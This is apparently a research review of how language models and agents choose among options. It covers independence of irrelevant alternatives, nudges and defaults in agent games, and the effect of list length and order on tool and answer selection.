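| Jev | 0.640 | 0.236 | 0.124 |

Jev's result for the right answer, which lost less than two percentage points, was close to what elimination by aspects predicts. But the paraphrase got only about a third of the 0.360 it shared with the wrong answer, where the theory predicts half. Rajput and colleagues recorded the result as intermediate because it failed their registered tests for both theories. The uneven split may reflect the paraphrases more than how Jev chooses. A language model helped draft the paraphrases, and a rewording that fits the text slightly less well than the original should get less than half.

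Violating independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) gives the better answer when someone adds a redundant label. A program that acts only when the right label has at least 60% probability would still act, whereas under Luce's rule it would stop because the new label would take probability from the right one.

### From 2 options to 255

The distortion grows with the length of the list. Rajput and colleagues kept A and B in the first two places and added up to 253 other labels, keeping the earlier ones each time. With labels from unrelated fields, the RMS shift was 0.26 nats at 4 options, 0.53 at 16, 0.83 at 64 and 1.02 at 255. With labels from the same field, used until they ran out, the shift reached 0.80. The unrelated labels together received only 6.8% of the probability at 255 options, but they moved the odds against the right answer by 0.31 nats on average. Accuracy also fell somewhat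 with long lists.

Adding up to 128 unrelated yes/no questions to the same call changed the average probability of the right answer by less than 0.001. This is expected, because Jev evaluates each question independently.

Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R (2026), in *Rigel-Ladon*, repeated the test on Laya, a small open model that reads a text and all the options in one pass. They tested the released version and one they had trained further, using messages written by another model. The odds of the right answer against a randomly chosen rival rose every time the number of options doubled, by 0.24 to 2.07 nats. These figures overstate the change a user would see, because they come from raw scores, which the software then scales down. In the version with the largest shifts, the software divides scores by 5, which leaves 0.16 to 0.41 nats per doubling.

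Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) also failed in Laya, but there the odds shifted toward the right answer, while Jev's long lists of unrelated labels shifted them away from it. The rivals and the added labels were chosen differently in the two studies, so the direction of the shift may depend on how they are chosen.

### Scoring each option separately

If a model scores each option without seeing the others, the others cannot affect the score. Rajput and colleagues checked this with two small models that they ran themselves. Kev-4B scores each option independently and then scales the scores to add up to 1. Adding an option changed its odds between two existing options by only 0.01 to 0.03 nats. Qwen3.5-4B-Base read the whole list in its prompt, and its probabilities came from how likely it was to write each option's label. Adding an option changed its odds by 0.70 to 1.10 nats,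 at least twice the change for Jev.

The second setup is the closest to an ordinary language model choosing from a prompt, but it doesn't represent capable models well. On the disputed texts, it chose correctly between two options only 55% of the time, compared with 73% for Jev, so some of its instability may come from guessing.

Kev-4B's steadiness is a drawback when one option paraphrases another. In the paraphrase test, adding a second wording of the wrong answer lowered the log-odds of the right answer against both wordings combined by 0.56 nats, enough to reduce a 50% chance to 36%. Luce's rule predicts a drop of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, for an exact copy.

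Jev can also score options separately if the program asks one yes/no question per option and picks the option with the highest probability of "yes". This nearly removed the dependence on the menu. No added option, and no list of up to 128, moved the ratio between two "yes" probabilities by more than 0.02 nats. But the yes/no method picked the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often than the ordinary question did on the same menus, and at 128 options its accuracy was 69%, against 85% for the ordinary question. Ties do not explain the gap, since even with full credit for every tie the yes/no method reached 78.5%, against 85.4%. The likely reason, given in *Joint or Per-Option?* (2026), is that a model that scores options one at a time cannot compare them directly. Two labels can both look right when the model sees them separately.

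Training can recover most of the accuracy lost when a model reads each option in isolation. Teng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Prism-1*, trained copies of Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B to read options this way, and trained other copies on the same data to read the full list. Without training, isolated reading was 3 to 6 points less accurate than full-list reading. After training, it matched full-list reading for Qwen and was 0.9 points behind for Gemma, on average over five tests. On the one test that had no matching training data, it remained about 4 points behind.

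In the list versions, adding an irrelevant option moved about 4 points of probability among the original options. In the isolated versions it moved none, which Luce's mathematics guarantees for any menu. This also applies to duplicates, so a second copy of an option takes probability from every other option in proportion to that option's probability. Teng and colleagues recommend merging duplicates before the model reads the menu. That works for exact copies, but when the wording differs, someone has to decide whether options such as "card delivery estimate" and "expected card delivery date" are the same.

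Jev's results carry over to agents only loosely. Jev writes no reasoning and chose among short labels, and every text had one right answer. An agent reads tool descriptions, may compare them in writing before it chooses, and often has several acceptable actions. Rajput and colleagues also tested only one version of one model, and about three quarters of the texts were too clear-cut to measure.

### Choosing between portfolios

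Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested IIA on models that do generate text, though each had to answer with a single letter. They added a third option to a menu and checked whether the odds between the first two changed. They did not test the similarly named independence axiom that economists use for lotteries. Under that axiom, someone who prefers gamble X to gamble Y should also prefer a coin toss between X and Z to a coin toss between Y and Z.

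Each option was an investment portfolio described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. One portfolio might return 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another might return 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. The third portfolio was always worse than both, for example returning 3% with a standard deviation of 30%. Because both of the others dominate it, it is not a decoy for either, and the attraction effect gives no reason to expect the odds between them to shift.

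For each menu, Buchanan and Foster corrected for position and calculated an index from the absolute shift in log-odds, |D|:

index = 2 / (1 + exp(|D|))

An index of 1 means no shift, and 0.5 means a shift of 1.1 nats. The last column below converts each model's average index into nats. The conversion is approximate because an average index does not correspond exactly to an average shift.

| Model | IIA index | Equivalent shift (nats) |
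|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.12 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.32 | 1.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.33 | 1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.50 | 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.50 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.64 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.80 | 0.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.82 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.92 | 0.2 |

The GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models date from 2024. The newer models do not look better as a group, and Gemma 4 has the lowest score of all.

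Of the 12 models Buchanan and Foster tested, 11 scored higher on IIA than on an axiom requiring them to treat two identical portfolios equally whatever their labels. These scores do not quite support their description of IIA as the weakest of the six axioms. The models did score clearly lower on IIA than on the axioms about content. Every model always favoured a portfolio with higher return and lower risk over a worse one, and most rarely contradicted their own rankings.

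The index also uses absolute shifts without subtracting noise, a problem the Jev study solved by running each menu twice. For the OpenAI and Anthropic models, Buchanan and Foster estimated probabilities from about fifty answers per menu, which puts log-odds off by roughly 0.3 nats even at a 50–50 split, so those models' true scores are probably somewhat higher. The open-weight models are not affected, because their probabilities could be read directly, and they include both the best and the worst scorers in the table.

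The index's other weakness is that an indecisive model can score well. Llama 3.1 8B barely responded to differences between portfolios, so it had only small log-odds to shift, while Gemma 4 responded about forty times as strongly. When Buchanan and Foster trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B to express the same attitude to risk with increasing strength, the index fell from 0.95 to 0.86 to 0.50. Decisiveness does not fully explain the scores, since Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was also decisive and scored 0.80.

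When a model strongly prefers one option, a large shift in the odds may never show in its behaviour. If Gemma 4 prefers one portfolio by 8 nats, a drop of 2.7 nats lowers its probability of choosing that portfolio from 99.97% to 99.5%. Buchanan and Foster find that the models' rankings are fairly stable but the strength of their preferences is not, and that changes in strength matter only when a model is nearly indifferent. Khan and colleagues found much the same in Laya. When they used its choices between pairs to predict its choices on a long menu, the predicted accuracy was within 4.7 points of the actual accuracy, but the predicted probabilities were off by 9 to 23 points.

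This also helps reconcile the portfolio results with the hiring experiments, where adding a third candidate dominated by both others made little difference. The hiring experiments measured average shares, in which shifts in opposite directions cancel out, while the portfolio index counts every shift regardless of direction.

Training can make the odds depend less on the other options, even when the model sees all the options together. When Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B only to follow a chosen attitude to risk, its index fell to 0.36 or 0.59, depending on the attitude. When they also penalised inconsistencies, including changes in the odds after adding a dominated portfolio, the index reached 0.95 and 0.80. The test menus were new but of the same kind as the training menus, so the improvement may not extend to other kinds of choices. Buchanan and Foster also let four models write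 out their reasoning, but they used those runs to measure position bias and attitudes to risk, and did not repeat the IIA test.

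## Do agents accept defaults and suggestions more readily than people?

Many agents accept defaults and suggestions more readily than people do, but the strongest reasoning models of 2025 behaved much like people. Rewording one sentence can have a larger effect than switching models. A high acceptance rate isn't in itself a fault. In the main experiment comparing models with people, accepting every default earned at least as much as people earned by being more selective.

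### The basket game

Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, adapted a game that Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths had designed for human players. The player sees a table with a row for each kind of prize and a column for each basket. The prize values are visible and always add up to 30 points. The cells, which show how many of each prize a basket holds, start out hidden. Each count lies between 0 and 10 and averages 5. Opening a cell usually costs 2 points. After opening as many cells as it likes, the player picks a basket and earns

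Σ (value of prize × number of that prize in the basket) − cost of the opened cells

Picking at random without opening anything earns 150 points on average (30 × 5), and the best strategy earns about 184.

The models received the table as text and played by calling tools, one to open a cell and one to select a basket. In half of the default games, they could also accept a default basket before opening anything. The default was always the basket with the most prizes, whatever those prizes were worth. Suppose there are two prizes, worth 19 and 11 points:

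| | Basket 1 (default) | Basket 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prize A, 19 points each | 4 | 8 |
| Prize B, 11 points each | 8 | 2 |
| Number of prizes | 12 | 10 |
| Payoff | 164 | 174 |

Basket 1 is the default because it holds more prizes, but basket 2 is worth 10 points more. A player who opened all four cells would discover this but lose 8 points doing so, and would finish with 166 points, only 2 more than by accepting the default without opening any.

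The model read in its instructions that the default earns the most when all prizes are worth the same, so the default worked like an honest recommendation. The model also had to call a tool to accept or decline it, and no basket took effect if it did neither, so it was not quite a default in the usual sense.

*LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), a preprint of the same study, covered eight models. The 2026 version, published in PNAS in June, adds six more, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and varies how much the models reason. Each model played roughly 300 to 340 games for each nudge and prompt style. The human figures come from the original experiments.

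### How often models followed the nudges

The table shows how often people and models followed four of the nudges. Models count as close to people if the difference was not statistically significant, so there could still be a moderate gap.

| Nudge | People | Models that followed it more often | Models close to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default basket | 88% | GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, o3 Mini and Claude 3 Haiku (100%); GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5 Mini (99%); Gemini 1.5 Flash (94%) | GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
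| Suggestion before the first choice | 35% | Eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Suggestion after the first choice | 25% | Many models, at 42% to 77% | GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Highlighted prize that is not the most valuable | 57% | Eight models, at 83% to 100% | GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet |

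Without a default, people chose the basket with the most prizes 51% of the time, and most models chose it about as often. The default raised that rate by 37 percentage points among people and by nearly 50 in the most compliant models.

These rates count a basket chosen at any point in the game. In the preprint, Gemini 1.5 Pro always declined the default at the start unless its prompt included examples of human play, but it later chose the same basket about as often as people did.

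### Accepting the default paid

The default raised people's average earnings in these games from 161 to 175 points. Cherep and colleagues report that GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, o3 Mini and Claude 3 Haiku, which took the default every time, all earned 179.5. The gap between those models and people wasn't statistically significant, but nothing suggests that people gained by being more selective.

Accepting the default made even more sense for models that searched badly. GPT-4o Mini often opened entire rows or columns, and without a default it earned 143 points, fewer than a random pick would have earned. The default added 37 points to its score.

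Cherep and colleagues argue that such gains hide a problem, because these models accept defaults indiscriminately and would accept bad ones too. The preprint supports this in part. Most models accepted the default about equally often whether or not it was the best basket. But so did people, and neither people nor models could have known whether it was the best, since all the cells were still hidden.

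A careful player could use the list of prize values to decide when to accept the default. If two prizes are worth 16 and 14 points, the basket with the most prizes is very likely a good one. If they are worth 28 and 2, the number of prizes is a poor guide to a basket's value, and opening a few cells is worthwhile. A model that accepts 100% of defaults does not distinguish between these cases, so it is fair to call its acceptance indiscriminate. In this game, though, accepting every default barely lowered the model's score.

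### Following suggestions could be costly

The suggested baskets were chosen at random, so blind acceptance had no such advantage. Each suggestion named one basket and revealed its fullest cell for free, for instance that basket 6 held 8 A prizes. Early suggestions came at the start of the game, while late ones offered an extra basket after the player had made a provisional choice. The free cell gave real information, but it made the basket look better than it was because it always showed the highest count.

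Players could ignore a suggestion without penalty. People earned 171 points without suggestions and 171 to 174 with them. GPT-4o also earned 171 without suggestions, but fewer than 160 with either kind. It scored at least 12 points lower in games that gave it more information and one more basket to choose from, which is the study's clearest case of compliance hurting the model's results.

For many of the other models, low earnings with suggestions are weaker evidence. Several already earned between 143 and 160 points without suggestions, so poor searching caused much of their shortfall.

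The late suggestions are also hard to interpret. Two models accepted them less often than people did, at 13% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7% for o3 Mini. A late suggestion competes with a basket the player has already chosen, often after opening some of its cells, so players should accept it less often than an early one, and people did too. Cherep and colleagues see a big drop between early and late acceptance as a sign that timing alone steers the model, since timing does not change what a random basket is worth, but the drop could also reflect this competition.

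The estimates also differ between versions of the study. The human acceptance rate for late suggestions was 34% in the preprint and 25% in PNAS, probably because the statistical model changed. Small differences between people and a particular language model in this part of the study therefore deserve little weight.

### Was the highlighting misleading?

In the highlighting games, opening a cell normally took 3 points, but the cells for one randomly chosen prize were discounted to 1 point each. Cherep and colleagues recorded which prize the player looked at first. When the discounted prize was also the most valuable, people looked at it first 94% of the time. When another prize was worth more, people looked at the discounted one first 57% of the time, while GPT-4o did so 83% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro always did.

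*AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026) goes too far in describing this as following misleading information, because the highlight marked a real discount. Suppose one prize is worth 13 points and costs 1 point to look up, while another is worth 16 and costs 3. The study counts starting with the first prize as suboptimal, but for 3 points the player can check the first prize in three baskets instead of the second in one. Starting with a discounted prize is a mistake when it is worth only 1 or 2 points, and the overall rates combine both situations.

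The discount also raised earnings, from 168 to 175 points for people and from 163 to 172 for GPT-4o in the preprint. Some weaker models made plain errors. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, started in the highlighted row only 1% of the time when that row was both the cheapest and the most valuable.

### Prompts, examples and reasoning

Cherep and colleagues tried two simple ways to make models less sensitive to nudges. They tested an instruction to reason step by step, and they tested adding 12 games played by people to the prompt. The example games made some models, particularly GPT-4o, search more like people, but neither method reduced the models' sensitivity to nudges much.

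Built-in reasoning helped more. GPT-5 took the default 99% of the time at its minimal reasoning setting, and less often as the setting rose. At medium effort, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro all took it less often than people did. GPT-5's acceptance of early suggestions fell more slowly, from 64% at minimal effort to 60% at low effort, compared with 35% for people. With highlighting, more effort made GPT-5 less likely to start in a cheap but less valuable row, but made Gemini 2.5 Pro more likely to start there.

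Cherep and colleagues estimate that in the default games, GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much to run at low reasoning effort as at minimal effort, and over 100 times as much at medium. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about three times as much when offered a default as when not, perhaps because it did extra reasoning to evaluate the offer.

Spending money on reasoning gained little in those games, because accepting every default already earned about 180 of a possible 184 points. Reasoning can help more when the nudge is uninformative. With random suggestions, only GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched human earnings.

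### Keeping the status quo

A menu can favour an option just by presenting it as the status quo. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023, updated February 2026), Horton, Filippas and Manning repeated a 1988 experiment by Samuelson and Zeckhauser. They asked models to choose among four ways of splitting a safety budget between cars and highways, such as 70/30 or 50/50, and presented each split in turn as the existing budget. The models answered as 24 characters, who varied in how important they thought each programme was and in whether they owned a car.

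All five models favoured whichever split was the status quo. The middle column below gives the effect as a shift in log-odds. The last column shows how often an option otherwise chosen a quarter of the time would be chosen after that shift.

| Model | Shift towards the status quo (nats) | 25% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.93 | 46% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.91 | 45% |
| DeepSeek | 0.76 | 42% |
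| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.70 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 31% |

The experiment shows that the label affects the models' choices, but not that those choices were wrong. Changing a real budget has costs, and an existing split may reflect what earlier planners knew. As with decoys, the models may also have learned the published result, a risk that Horton and colleagues acknowledge.

### One sentence can undo a default

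*Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) tests defaults in two games for groups of four. In the extraction game, each player takes between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared resource, and each token is worth less the more the group takes. In the contribution game, each player pays between 0 and 30 into a common fund, and everyone loses 90% of their remaining money if the total is below 60.

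The prompt included a number already filled in for the model, followed by one of four sentences. The seven models were GPT-5.1, three sizes of GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 9B. They answered with a number and no written reasoning. Montero-Porras and colleagues measured the default's effect as the probability that a model gave that number when it was the default, minus the probability that it gave the same number when there was no default.

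| Sentence after the number | Pull, extraction game | Pull, contribution game |
|---|---|---|
| The number is pre-selected and the model can change it | 53 points | 41 points |
| The number is pre-filled and the model may keep it or choose another | 70 points | 43 points |
| The number is "shown by default; select whatever number you prefer" | 42 points | 15 points |
| "The system suggests" the number; choose your preferred number | 70 points | 32 points |

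The averages hide large differences. When the default in the extraction game was 18, Llama 3.3 gave that number a probability of 99% after the first sentence and 0% after the third. For GPT-5.4, the probability fell from 96% to 18%. There is no strategic reason to take 26 tokens, but GPT-5.1 gave 26 a probability of 98% when it was the default, and 97% even when told to choose whatever it preferred. The default strongly affected Gemma 4 in the extraction game but had no effect on it in the contribution game.

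Montero-Porras and colleagues attribute the third sentence's weak influence to its permissive style. They may well be right, but the fourth sentence also invites the model to choose freely, and its influence was among the strongest in the extraction game. The experiment tested only one sentence per style, so it can't show which words made the difference.

They also compared the models with people who had played the extraction game. With no default, people took 14.4 tokens on average. A cooperative default of 11 moved their average 44% of the way to the default, and a selfish default of 23 moved it 63% of the way. On average, the models moved 110% of the way to the cooperative default, overshooting it, and 59% of the way to the selfish one. So the models followed the cooperative default much more than people did, and the selfish one about equally. But the models differed so much that their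 average predicts little about any one of them.

### Preselected products on a web page

In all these experiments the default was a line of text. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (September 2026), Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues tested agents that operate a graphical interface, reading web pages and clicking on them as a person would.

The agents shopped for a meal with friends in a simulated grocery store with six categories, such as bread and coffee, and two products in each. For a third of the agents, one product in each category was already selected when the page opened, making it a true default. Another third saw one product labeled as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category, and the rest saw neither. Half the agents in each group used no reasoning and half used high reasoning. The 3,600 agents made 21,600 choices.

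Halimeh and colleagues made one product the target for half the agents and its rival the target for the other half, so without a nudge agents should choose the target 50% of the time, and they did.

The default raised this to an estimated 92% without reasoning and 86% with it. The satisfaction label raised it to 96% and 98%. The effect of the default varied a lot between models:

| Model | Default kept, no reasoning | Default kept, high reasoning |
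|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 93% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 90% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 89% | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | 48% |

With high reasoning, the default did not detectably influence Gemini 3.5 Flash. Halimeh and colleagues tentatively suggest that reasoning reduces the default's influence more in larger models than in smaller ones. Only two of the three larger models showed this pattern, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 barely changed.

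They interpret the opposite effects of reasoning as a shift from one kind of influence to another. But the satisfaction label is a doubtful example of undue influence. Choosing the loaf with happier customers is sensible when two look equally good, and an agent that thinks harder should notice the label more. The default gave no such reason to choose a loaf, but the user had stated no preferences, so keeping the preselected bread did no obvious harm. Some agents may also have assumed that the user had already chosen the preselected product.

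Halimeh and colleagues report that the agents responded more strongly than the people in the 2021 experiment on which they based the store. The size of the gap is uncertain because they tested no people themselves and translated the materials from German.

### Does the effect survive many steps?

In the grocery task, an agent had to open the store, go through six categories and reach a summary page where it could still change any product before confirming. The percentages above describe the confirmed baskets, so the chance to review did not remove the effect of the default. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, Cherep and colleagues also mention large effects of nudges in realistic online shops.

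But the grocery task and the basket game are both short. A basket game took 1 to 12 steps, and each grocery choice stood alone, so keeping the wrong milk did not make the next choice harder. On a longer job, a bad default could do more damage because later work builds on it, or less because the agent sees the consequences and corrects them. When people played the extraction game repeatedly, the default's effect faded over the rounds after the default was removed, but Montero-Porras and colleagues gave their models only one round.

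## How do the number and order of options change a choice?

Language models choose less accurately from longer lists. Even GPT-5.4, a strong model from 2026, picked the right diagnosis from a list of 640 only about half the time. When a question has one right answer, the order of the options matters less than it did in 2023. Order can still determine which option a model picks when the options are nearly equal, as they often are for an agent choosing a tool or supplier.

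### Three things that grow with a list

A longer list gives the model more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a model has a 0.5% chance of preferring any particular wrong option to the right one, however long the list is, and these errors are independent. It will choose the right option 98% of the time from a list of 5, 45% from a list of 160 and 4% from a list of 640.

Longer lists also tend to contain more near-duplicates, such as two calculators that differ only in their input units, and they put more text between the first and last options. Merging duplicates and trimming descriptions can reduce these problems, but only a shorter list removes chances of error.

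Caliari and Petri (2025), in *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload*, define choice overload in people narrowly, as a breach of regularity that leaves the chooser worse off. For example, a shopper might buy one of six jams but walk away from a shelf of 24, because the extra jams have made the shopper more likely to buy nothing. They distinguish two possible causes: on a large menu, people may get worse at telling good options from bad, or they may stop considering some options.

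Most tests of models measure accuracy on questions with one right answer. If new wrong options only draw choices away from the right one, accuracy falls but regularity holds. An agent that calls no tool is the nearest match to the jam shopper. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026), which used models such as Qwen3-MAX, the share of cases with no tool call rose from 8% to 19% as the tool list grew. But 120 tools took up more than 166,000 tokens, so the amount of text may have mattered more than the number of options.

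### From 5 options to 640

*Overwhelmed by Choice* (Lin, Seth and colleagues, 2026) varied the list length from 5 to 160 options, with exactly one right answer in each list. The tasks included finding the right passage for a question (HotpotQA), making a medical diagnosis (MIMIC) and classifying scientific papers (arXiv). The models were mostly small open models from the Qwen3, Gemma, Llama and Phi families, with GPT-5.4 added for the diagnosis task.

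The last column below is a benchmark calculated from the 5-option result. It assumes that each wrong option adds an equal and independent risk of error, so if accuracy with four wrong options is a, accuracy with 159 is a^(159/4).

| Model and task | 5 options | 160 options | 160 options, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, passages | 88.0% | 28.7% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, passages | 95.3% | 62.2% | 15% |
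| Qwen3-30B, passages | 99.3% | 91.2% | 76% |
| GPT-5.4, diagnosis | 98.5% | 77.5% | 55% |

Every model beat the benchmark, so the fall in accuracy doesn't by itself show that models get worse at comparing options. The benchmark is crude, because some questions stay easy no matter how many wrong answers are listed. On longer lists of diagnoses, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to 68% at 320 options and 49% at 640. Qwen3-30B scored about 9% at 640, and the two smaller models scored close to zero.

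Lin and colleagues tried to rule out text length as the whole explanation by padding prompts with up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant sentences. On the passage task, the padding barely changed accuracy for Llama and Qwen and raised it for Phi. On the diagnosis task, it lowered each model's average accuracy by 2.5 to 6.5 points. The padding is an imperfect control because it repeated the same few sentences and was at most about half as long as a 160-option prompt. The arXiv task is more convincing because accuracy still fell with a list of 160 options that totaled only about 1,400 tokens, or 9 per option on average.

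Lin and colleagues also tracked each option's score, the log-probability the model assigns to that option's number as the answer. As the lists got longer, the right answer's score fell sharply while the wrong answers' scores stayed fairly steady. In Llama and Phi, the best wrong answer eventually scored higher than the right one on average. They conclude that the models lose confidence in the right answer rather than face more convincing wrong ones.

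The scores don't show whether adding options changes how the model judges each one. Under Luce's rule, extra wrong answers lower the right answer's probability even if the model judges every option as before. The probability of the best wrong answer can still hold steady, because a longer list is likely to include a stronger wrong answer.

The experiments on order give better evidence of a change in how the models choose. When the models chose from a list of 160 diagnoses, with the right answers spread evenly through it, Llama made 81% of its picks from the first fifth of the list, Phi 69% and Qwen3-30B 46%. The pattern remained when Lin and colleagues numbered the options in reverse, so a bias toward low numbers does not explain it.

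In another experiment, the researchers first identified the wrong answer that Llama tended to choose, then inserted the right answer at different points in the list. The later the right answer came, the more often Llama still chose the wrong one. Luce's rule cannot explain this, because only the order of the options changed.

### Reasoning, shuffling and splitting the list

Lin and colleagues tried to get more careful answers by asking models to reason step by step, criticise their first choice before answering, study worked examples, or compare options two at a time. Some of these methods raised accuracy, but accuracy still fell as the number of options grew.

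Step-by-step reasoning did little to stop the right answer's lead from shrinking or to reduce the preference for early options. Comparing options in pairs avoids putting the whole list in one prompt, but a longer list requires more comparisons, and each can introduce an error. These tests used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-4B, so they provide little evidence about large models trained to reason at length.

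Changing the procedure seemed to help more. One method splits the list into groups, picks a winner from each and repeats until one option remains. For Llama on 160 passages, this raised accuracy from 57.5% to 71% but required 42 model calls per question. If the model eliminates the right answer in an early group, it can't choose it later.

The other method shuffles the list several times, collects the picks and makes a final choice among them. Lin and colleagues report 76.5% for this method, with about six calls. But when they repeated the test with five random seeds, the average was 54.4%, below the single-call result. The gain from shuffling is doubtful until someone explains this discrepancy.

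### How many tools should an agent see?

An agent's action set can include hundreds of tools, so developers often add a search step that gives the agent only a shortlist. But the search also works less well on long lists. In *Beyond Static Tools*, Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026) describe "tool overload" in agents that solve scientific problems with GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o or Qwen2.5-7B, all from 2024 or earlier. The search fetched three tools for each sub-task, regardless of the size of the tool library. Growing the library from 100 to 500 tools lowered accuracy in nine of twelve combinations of model and subject, and by an average of 2.4 points across all twelve.

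Lu and colleagues blame near-duplicates, which push the right tool out of the search results and are hard for the model to tell apart. This explanation is consistent with the set-up, since the shortlist stayed the same length, but they did not test the effect of similarity separately.

Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) measured both shortlisting and selection in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* A keyword search ranked 370 tools for each of 120 requests, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to pick one tool from the resulting shortlist. Overall success is the chance that the right tool is on the shortlist multiplied by the chance that Claude picks it when it is there.

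| Tools shown | Right tool present | Picked when present | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| 2.2 on average (adaptive) | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

Claude scored perfectly with one tool because it had no alternative. The search ranked the right tool first for 78 requests and between second and fifth for another 23. When Claude saw five tools instead of one, it missed 4 of the 78 but got 14 of the 23 right, for a net gain of ten requests.

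The adaptive method tries to vary the length of the shortlist with the difficulty of the request. A small program reads down the search results and decides after each tool whether to stop. Repantis and colleagues trained it with a measure they call bits over random:

bits = log₂ (P_observed / P_random)

P_observed is how often the shortlist contains the right tool, and P_random is how often a random shortlist of the same length would. With one right tool among N, a random shortlist of K tools contains it with probability K/N. Doubling the shortlist's length therefore lowers the score by one bit unless the search finds the right tool more often. In training, the program's reward was log₂(N/K) if the shortlist contained the right tool and zero if it did not, minus a small penalty for each step.

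When the list contained the right tool, Claude picked it more often from the resulting adaptive lists than from the fixed list of five. Repantis and colleagues take this as evidence that fewer distractors help Claude choose. Part of the difference arises because this comparison leaves out requests where the list lacked the right tool, and short lists contain it mostly when the request is easy. On the 23 harder requests, Claude picked the right tool 77% of the time when the adaptive list contained it, compared with 61% for the fixed list. But the adaptive list contained it only 62% of the time, so Claude's overall success rate was about 48% with adaptive lists and 61% with the fixed list. Across all 120 requests, Claude picked the right tool only two more times with the fixed list.

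The measure is biased towards short lists. In this test, a list of one tool scores 7.9 bits and a list of five scores 6.0, even though more requests succeeded with five. The measure helps spot a search step that adds nothing, but overall success is the better guide to how long the list should be.

*The 99% Success Paradox* (Repantis, Singh and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent with 58 tools, four of them suitable for the task. A random shortlist of five includes a suitable tool 31% of the time, so a search that always includes one scores 1.7 bits on the paper's measure of improvement over chance. Showing the agent all 58 tools scores zero. The paper links this to agents picking the wrong tool, but the zero only shows that the list hasn't been narrowed. The agent may still choose well from it.

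Those 58 tools did take up about 55,000 tokens, which is a drawback in itself. In *ComplexMCP* (2026), several models completed fewer tasks as the number of irrelevant tools grew.

### How a first-place bias passes for a preference

To measure position bias, researchers usually rotate the list of options. A, B, C becomes B, C, A and then C, A, B, so each option appears once in every position. They can then measure how often the answer changes, how often the model picks each position, or how accuracy varies with the position of the correct answer.

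Suppose three models choose between suppliers A and B, and each has a bias that multiplies the odds of choosing the supplier listed first by four. Without this bias, one model would choose each supplier equally often, one would choose A four times as often as B, and one would choose B four times as often as A.

| Real preference | Picks A when A is first | Picks A when A is second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
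| None | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| A, 4 to 1 | 94% | 50% | 72% |
| B, 4 to 1 | 50% | 6% | 28% |

An experimenter who always lists A first will conclude that the indifferent model prefers A and that the model that prefers B is indifferent. Averaging the results from both orders corrects the direction of these findings but still understates the strength of preferences. A model that prefers one option 4 to 1 should choose it 80% of the time, but the average is 72%.

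Biases of this size have occurred in practice. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), the rate at which older models chose the first of two texts ranged from 11% in one run with GPT-3.5 to 92% in one with Llama 3.1 70B.

### Position bias then and now

Early findings came from multiple-choice tests. In 2023, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found that reordering the answers produced accuracy gaps of roughly 13% to 75%, depending on the test, and suggested that models were most sensitive to order when uncertain between their top two or three answers. Another study that year traced much of the bias to the labels A, B, C and D, according to *Bits or permutations?* (2026).

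Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated this kind of test on newer models. They asked about 14,000 general-knowledge questions with the right answer always in position A, then repeated them with it always in B, then C, then D. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each model's accuracy at its best and worst positions. The last three columns are for prompts that asked the model to think step by step. The Chinese and Arabic tests used a smaller sample.

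| Model | English, direct answer | English | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 9.0 |
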